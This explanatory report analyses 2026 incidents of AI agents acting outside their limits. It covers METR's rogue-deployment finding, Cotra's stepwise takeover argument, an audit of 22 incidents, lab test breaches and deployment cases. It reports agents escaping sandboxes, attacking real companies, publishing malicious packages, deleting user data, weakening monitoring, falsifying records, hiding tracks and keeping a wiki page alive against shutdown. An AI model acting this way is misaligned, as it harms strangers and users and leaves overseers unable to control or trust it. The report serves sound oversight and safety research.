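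For now, the models that are easiest to hide are much less capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The most capable models need data centres, where people can find them and switch them off. This protection would fail if small models became good enough to do serious harm, or if large ones learned to hide inside a data centre. The people who study AI companies from the inside worry about the second possibility.

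### METR's finding on rogue deployments

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that keeps running without the developer's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment.

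The evidence included 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra privileges, made up results or tried to cover their tracks.

The words "plausibly" and "minimal" limit METR's warning. Starting a few unauthorised agents is much easier than keeping them running while a company looks for them. METR also did not report that anyone had lost track of a deployment in this way. Still, it published the warning about two months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

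Even the July attack was not clearly a rogue deployment. OpenAI had launched the runs and knew they were still going, though it did not know what the agents were doing. The programs that agents installed on other companies' machines were closer to a rogue deployment, since nobody had approved them.

### Cotra's argument that July was more than halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra's warning about hidden deployments is part of a larger argument that the July attack came alarmingly close to something much worse. In a passage that Platformer quotes, Cotra puts it at "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. This describes a distance, not a probability. The argument runs roughly as follows:

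1. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved one agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents shared ambitious projects that outlasted individual runs, and some falsified their own records.
2. Another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company.
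3. Leading agents will probably be able to establish one within six months, which means by the end of February 2027.
4. The hidden agents could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control its operations and its future models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the agents could take power by force.

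The 50% figure depends on the first two steps, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. A lasting deployment may also be much harder than what the agents have done so far. In July they faced a company that was not running its best monitors and whose leaders had not understood the warnings. A lasting deployment would have to survive a search by people who knew what to look for. OpenAI has since delayed its largest training run and added monitoring, and its tests suggest that ordinary safeguards cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. The argument holds only if agents improve faster than these defences. Cotra has some support on this point from Ethan Perez, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and says that "no lab has a robust solution".

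The agents' motive is also uncertain. They were trying to pass a test, and an agent with that aim has no obvious use for a deployment that outlasts the test. But OpenAI found that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. An aim like that could continue after any particular task ends, which makes this one of the more worrying findings for Cotra's second step.

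The evidence is mixed on whether hidden agents could recruit newer models. Agents based on another model used what their predecessors had left behind on 19 July. But some agents that read the message board in July refused to take part, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Nobody outside the company knows how well this training works.

Patel doubts that the agents set up anything lasting, because people would have noticed by now, but that reasoning applies only to July. Cotra accepts that those agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, and thinks they could easily have been sneakier if their target had been human investigators instead of a program that marks a test. This is plausible but untested. Fooling such a program takes different skills from hiding from a whole security team for months, and METR saw very little of that kind of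 hiding.

Cotra's last step also depends on people continuing to hand over work without noticing. Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads show that people are already handing over work, but a company that found a hidden deployment could still stop it.

The argument gives companies a strong reason to check for hidden deployments now. It is much weaker as an estimate of how near a takeover is, because each step could fail for reasons that the July evidence doesn't cover. The forecast for February is the most specific part, but waiting until then won't test it properly, because a hidden deployment could exist without anyone having found it.

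### Measurements that would test the argument

A company could test its detection most directly by letting a trusted outside team hide a harmless deployment in its systems, without warning the security staff, and recording how long the staff took to find it. Repeating this every few months would show whether detection was improving faster than the agents. The company could also try to match all the computing power it uses to approved work. A growing unexplained share would be a bad sign, though agents might also hide their work inside approved tasks.

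Researchers could test whether newer models would join an existing group by giving them copies of the July messages inside a sealed sandbox and counting how many helped, refused or reported the messages to a person. Comparing models from before and after OpenAI's new training would show whether the training made a difference. The same experiment could record, as Google did, how often the models broke a rule without mentioning it in their reasoning. If this became more common, a low number of alerts would be less reassuring.

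METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such research could show whether agents would have gone further in July under other conditions. METR's own investigation could not cover this because OpenAI had made the main model unavailable.

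Experiments on self-copying should use networks with passwords, ordinary monitoring and a team trying to remove the copies. They should report both how many machines the model reaches and how many copies remain after a week. If normal defences eliminated the copies, and security staff usually found a planted deployment within hours, Cotra's later steps would look much less likely. If newer models joined in and the planted deployment went unnoticed for weeks, it would be hard to keep calling the scenario speculative.

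## Is the problem confined to tests?

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and so did most of the other serious cases that companies have made public. Testers had often switched off protections that customers get. After two more sets of tests went wrong, OpenAI stressed in August that the conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment". But some agents have exceeded their limits in ordinary use too, so better-run laboratories might not solve most of the problem, and people who use agents at work or at home may have reason to worry. The published record is a poor guide to how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary use.

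### How Bouke counted 22 incidents

Only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit happened in deployment.

| Where the incident began | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 12 | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Internal tests | 6 | Palisade's shutdown experiment |
| Training or evaluation environments that reached public services | 3 | The takeover of a German wiki |
| Deployment | 1 | The deletion of a company's live database |

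In Bouke's collection, 95% of incidents happened in laboratories, but that proportion depends heavily on which incidents Bouke counted. Each one needed a primary source, meaning a report by the developer or evaluator, a government or safety institute, or a regulator. Bouke used press coverage only for dates and context, and public incident databases only to find primary sources. These rules are sensible for a study that needs reliable details of each run, but they exclude most of what goes wrong in ordinary use, because a customer who loses some files doesn't write a technical report, and the developer may never hear about it. Bouke searched until two rounds of queries in a row produced nothing new, and warns that the counts describe only this collection.

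The line between testing and use is also less clear than it appears in the table. In May, an OpenAI model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Bouke classes this case as an evaluation, but the model was in internal use at the time, and thezvi, a newsletter on AI, praises OpenAI for pausing that internal deployment to build new safeguards. The two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October were doing ordinary internal coding, and their cases came too late for the audit. If a company's own daily work counts as use, the total for deployment is higher than one.

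### What companies look for and what they publish

Anthropic found its incidents because it went looking for them after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

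That search was thorough, but the transcripts Anthropic lists come from its own testing, training and internal logs. A developer can keep every transcript of a test and read it months later. In ordinary use, customers expect more privacy, and any damage may be on a machine the developer can't see. Tests probably look worse than ordinary use partly because they are much easier to inspect.

The number of evaluation incidents is also misleading because six of Bouke's 12 took place in tests built by one firm, Irregular. These were all four of Anthropic's incidents, one involving Google's Gemini and one involving a Meta model. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular confirmed the Gemini case had the same security causes as those at other companies. A person familiar with the matter also said that Irregular and the companies had not fully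 agreed on testing procedures. Six incidents from one firm's faulty setup are much weaker evidence about testing in general than six unrelated failures would be.

Irregular says it told all the companies concerned in late July. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises the company for keeping quiet for months. Audits like Bouke's will include companies that publish promptly sooner than those that wait until a newspaper contacts them.

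### Five cases from tests and training

Accounts of the Australian case differ on what the agent entered. Bouke calls the site a government statistics portal, but the Record story Bouke cites is headlined "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal". A site publishing statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, would fit both descriptions. The headline might suggest that the agent reached patients' records, but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor. In October, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) described an OpenAI model that got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. This may be the same incident, since both happened in June and involved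 government statistics. But OpenAI did not immediately answer when Fortune asked which website it was, so it is safer not to assume that the hospital-bed data was part of the Australian case.

The owner of a dormant German wiki lost control of it, although nobody had set out to attack it. Agents in training used the site as a message board, and eSecurity Planet reports that they also posted about getting round their sandbox and preserving information in case individual agents were shut down. When the administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Researchers also traced related traffic to a web-fetching service called ChatGPT-User. The name suggests a product, but Bouke places the case in training. An outsider who saw only the traffic could hardly have told which it was. Nolan (2026),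 in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI said nothing publicly for weeks. Engadget quotes OpenAI's explanation that it considered the case similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its test, so no agent had to escape from anything. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. A Mythos agent submitted malicious code to a software project. When people publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also tried to persuade real people to run harmful files. AISI found that a mistake in the instructions had led some agents to believe that no approved solution existed, but others behaved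 the same way when they had everything they needed. Earlier runs also affected later ones, because agents reused accounts and instructions that previous agents had left online. AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Opus reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to the company's later report, deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems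 installed it, including one belonging to a security company, and Mythos used credentials from that system to go further. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by July, and neither had noticed.

Gemini did roughly what an overseer would want, but later than they would want. In May, while taking a hacking test, it entered the systems of three real companies by guessing passwords in one case and using publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Here too, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. According to Sabin, Gemini stopped each time as soon as it identified the company as real. It had already broken in by then, but stopping limited the breach.

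It isn't clear how reliably agents stop in this way. An internal research model at Anthropic scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's systems and then stopped when it identified the company as real. When Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. Re-running Gemini's tests in the same way would show whether its three stops were more reliable.

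### Would the same agents misbehave outside a test?

In July, Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. A customer's agent would seldom make that mistake, since nobody tells it that its surroundings are simulated. If that explanation was right, the incidents would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

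In September Anthropic largely withdrew it, and now thinks that the models read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, Mythos acknowledged that it might cause harm but mostly went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

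This makes the incidents more relevant to ordinary use, because an agent can read evidence selectively without a fictional setting. It could just as easily conclude that a user wouldn't mind, or that a file had been abandoned. Anthropic still thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyber-attack. AISI also reports no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

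Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos test, but not well. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. The 30% figure isn't an estimate of how often a customer's agent would attack somebody.

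### What goes wrong in ordinary use

The one deployment case in Bouke's audit is the July 2025 deletion of a database by an agent made by Replit, a company whose software builds programs for its users. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything or switched off its safeguards for a test. Bouke records that the agent took a prohibited route, that its permissions on a live system let it through, and that it carried on when it should have stopped. With those permissions, it didn't need to find a flaw or steal a password. The public heard about the deletion that month, which isn't surprising because the agent had destroyed its own user's data.

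A case involving Gemini 3.5, a 2026 model, looks similar but has weaker evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists a coding agent that reportedly caused an outage on a live web portal and then produced false records of the recovery. If this is accurate, the false records may have been more dangerous than the outage, because people need to know what is broken before they can repair it. The entry is based on two reports, which Google had not verified. Without a primary source, the case would not qualify for Bouke's audit.

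Other cases from 2026 have better support. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, described how an agent with access to her email deleted messages from her inbox in bulk. OpenAI itself disclosed the two October cases in which agents weakened its monitoring.

In all these cases the agents damaged or weakened systems that somebody had given them access to, whereas the agents in the best-known tests attacked strangers' systems. The difference is partly that the testers had asked for attacks, and often gave agents a long time to run and a way onto the internet. A customer's coding agent usually starts with access to the user's files and passwords, so a careless decision is enough to do serious damage. Better sandboxes for hacking tests would not have protected Replit's customer.

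### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Forlini does not say how many arose in products. Fortune's September and October reports describe ten of the 19. These come mainly from training and testing, and none clearly arose from a customer's use of a product. In the most recent, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

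Some of the 19 are types of behaviour that occurred repeatedly, not single events. One covers notes in which a model told itself not to be subservient, and Forlini reported in September that this had happened 27 times. Another covers notes about concealing mistakes from the person overseeing the model, which OpenAI says it saw "many" times. OpenAI also says that a model invented a citation more than once, first in October 2025, although Fortune's later article dates the earliest incident to January 2026. Dividing 19 by the amount of testing therefore would not show how often these behaviours occur.

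OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the first six reports as behaviour the company had observed over the previous six months. The framework covers deployment as well as training and evaluation, so OpenAI could have included cases from its products. Their apparent absence may mean that the products are safer, or it may reflect where OpenAI has been looking, since Forlini quotes the company as extending its monitoring to "all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic", which is training and testing. Unless OpenAI monitors its products just as closely, its list will still consist mostly of laboratory cases, regardless of how its customers' agents behave.

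In several of the 19 cases, agents attacked outsiders although nobody had told them to hack. One model, answering a routine question about earnings in a California county, used exposed credentials without permission, still failed to find the figures and made some up. The model that took the hospital-bed data was doing a research task, and it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical. On 26 June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

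These cases still came from training runs or tests, but they involved looking up figures and paying for things, which people also ask consumer agents to do. They are therefore more relevant to products like Dots than another failed hacking test would be.

### A hundredfold reduction

OpenAI has evidence that the protections in its products greatly reduce attacks on outside systems. In its ExploitGym experiments after the July attack, the standing instructions and software of Codex, its coding agent, cut these attacks to less than 1% of the rate under lighter research instructions. OpenAI calls those experiments preliminary. It also reports that the tendency to attack outside systems "can drop over 100x" with the ChatGPT setup.

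The comparison is useful because the tasks stayed the same while the instructions and software changed. But OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates or the number of runs. "Can drop" could also describe either the typical result or the best one. And the figure doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

Rare events take many runs to measure. Suppose that agents with light instructions compromised other systems in 10% of runs. A hundredfold reduction would bring this to 0.1%. If OpenAI then ran each of the 898 ExploitGym tasks once with its product setup and saw no compromise, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow a true rate as high as about 0.33%, or only a thirtyfold reduction. OpenAI would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

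Even if the safeguards do cut incidents a hundredfold, there could still be many or almost none, depending on how often incidents happen without them. Meta's Muse would produce about ten million runs if every account holder gave it one task.

| Rate without product safeguards | Rate after a hundredfold cut | Expected incidents in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
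| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

The top row is far too pessimistic for ordinary use, because customers rarely ask for the kind of work in ExploitGym. Nobody has published figures showing which of the other rows is closer. The hundredfold figure may not apply to ordinary tasks. Standing instructions against attacking other systems may work very well on a hacking test but do little when an agent misreads a request to tidy a folder. Deleting a database that the agent has permission to change would not count as compromising infrastructure in OpenAI's evaluation, nor would deleting a user's passwords, as agents did in the study by Qu and colleagues.

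However, the figure leaves out some of the protection that customers get. OpenAI's products also have filters for dangerous requests, which OpenAI says would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and Codex users can turn on auto-review. Anthropic tested similar protections on its three main incidents. The filters it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos case, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Extra layers of protection add less safety if the same bad reasoning can get past more than one of them.

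Transformer objects to relying on safeguards for a different reason: people can remove them. Companies run models internally without guardrails, and AISI has found general methods of getting past the guardrails on GPT-5.6. A customer who used one of these methods would make the product behave more like the research version, perhaps without knowing what else had changed.

A better measure would be the number of out-of-scope actions per million tasks in actual products, with separate figures for actions that affect the user and actions that affect a stranger. Developers could estimate it from a random sample of customers who agreed to let reviewers read their agents' records. Anthropic already publishes a similar figure for its own agents, the rate at which its monitor blocks their actions. The same figure for customers' agents would be more useful than a longer list of incidents, especially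 if outsiders could check how the company counted.
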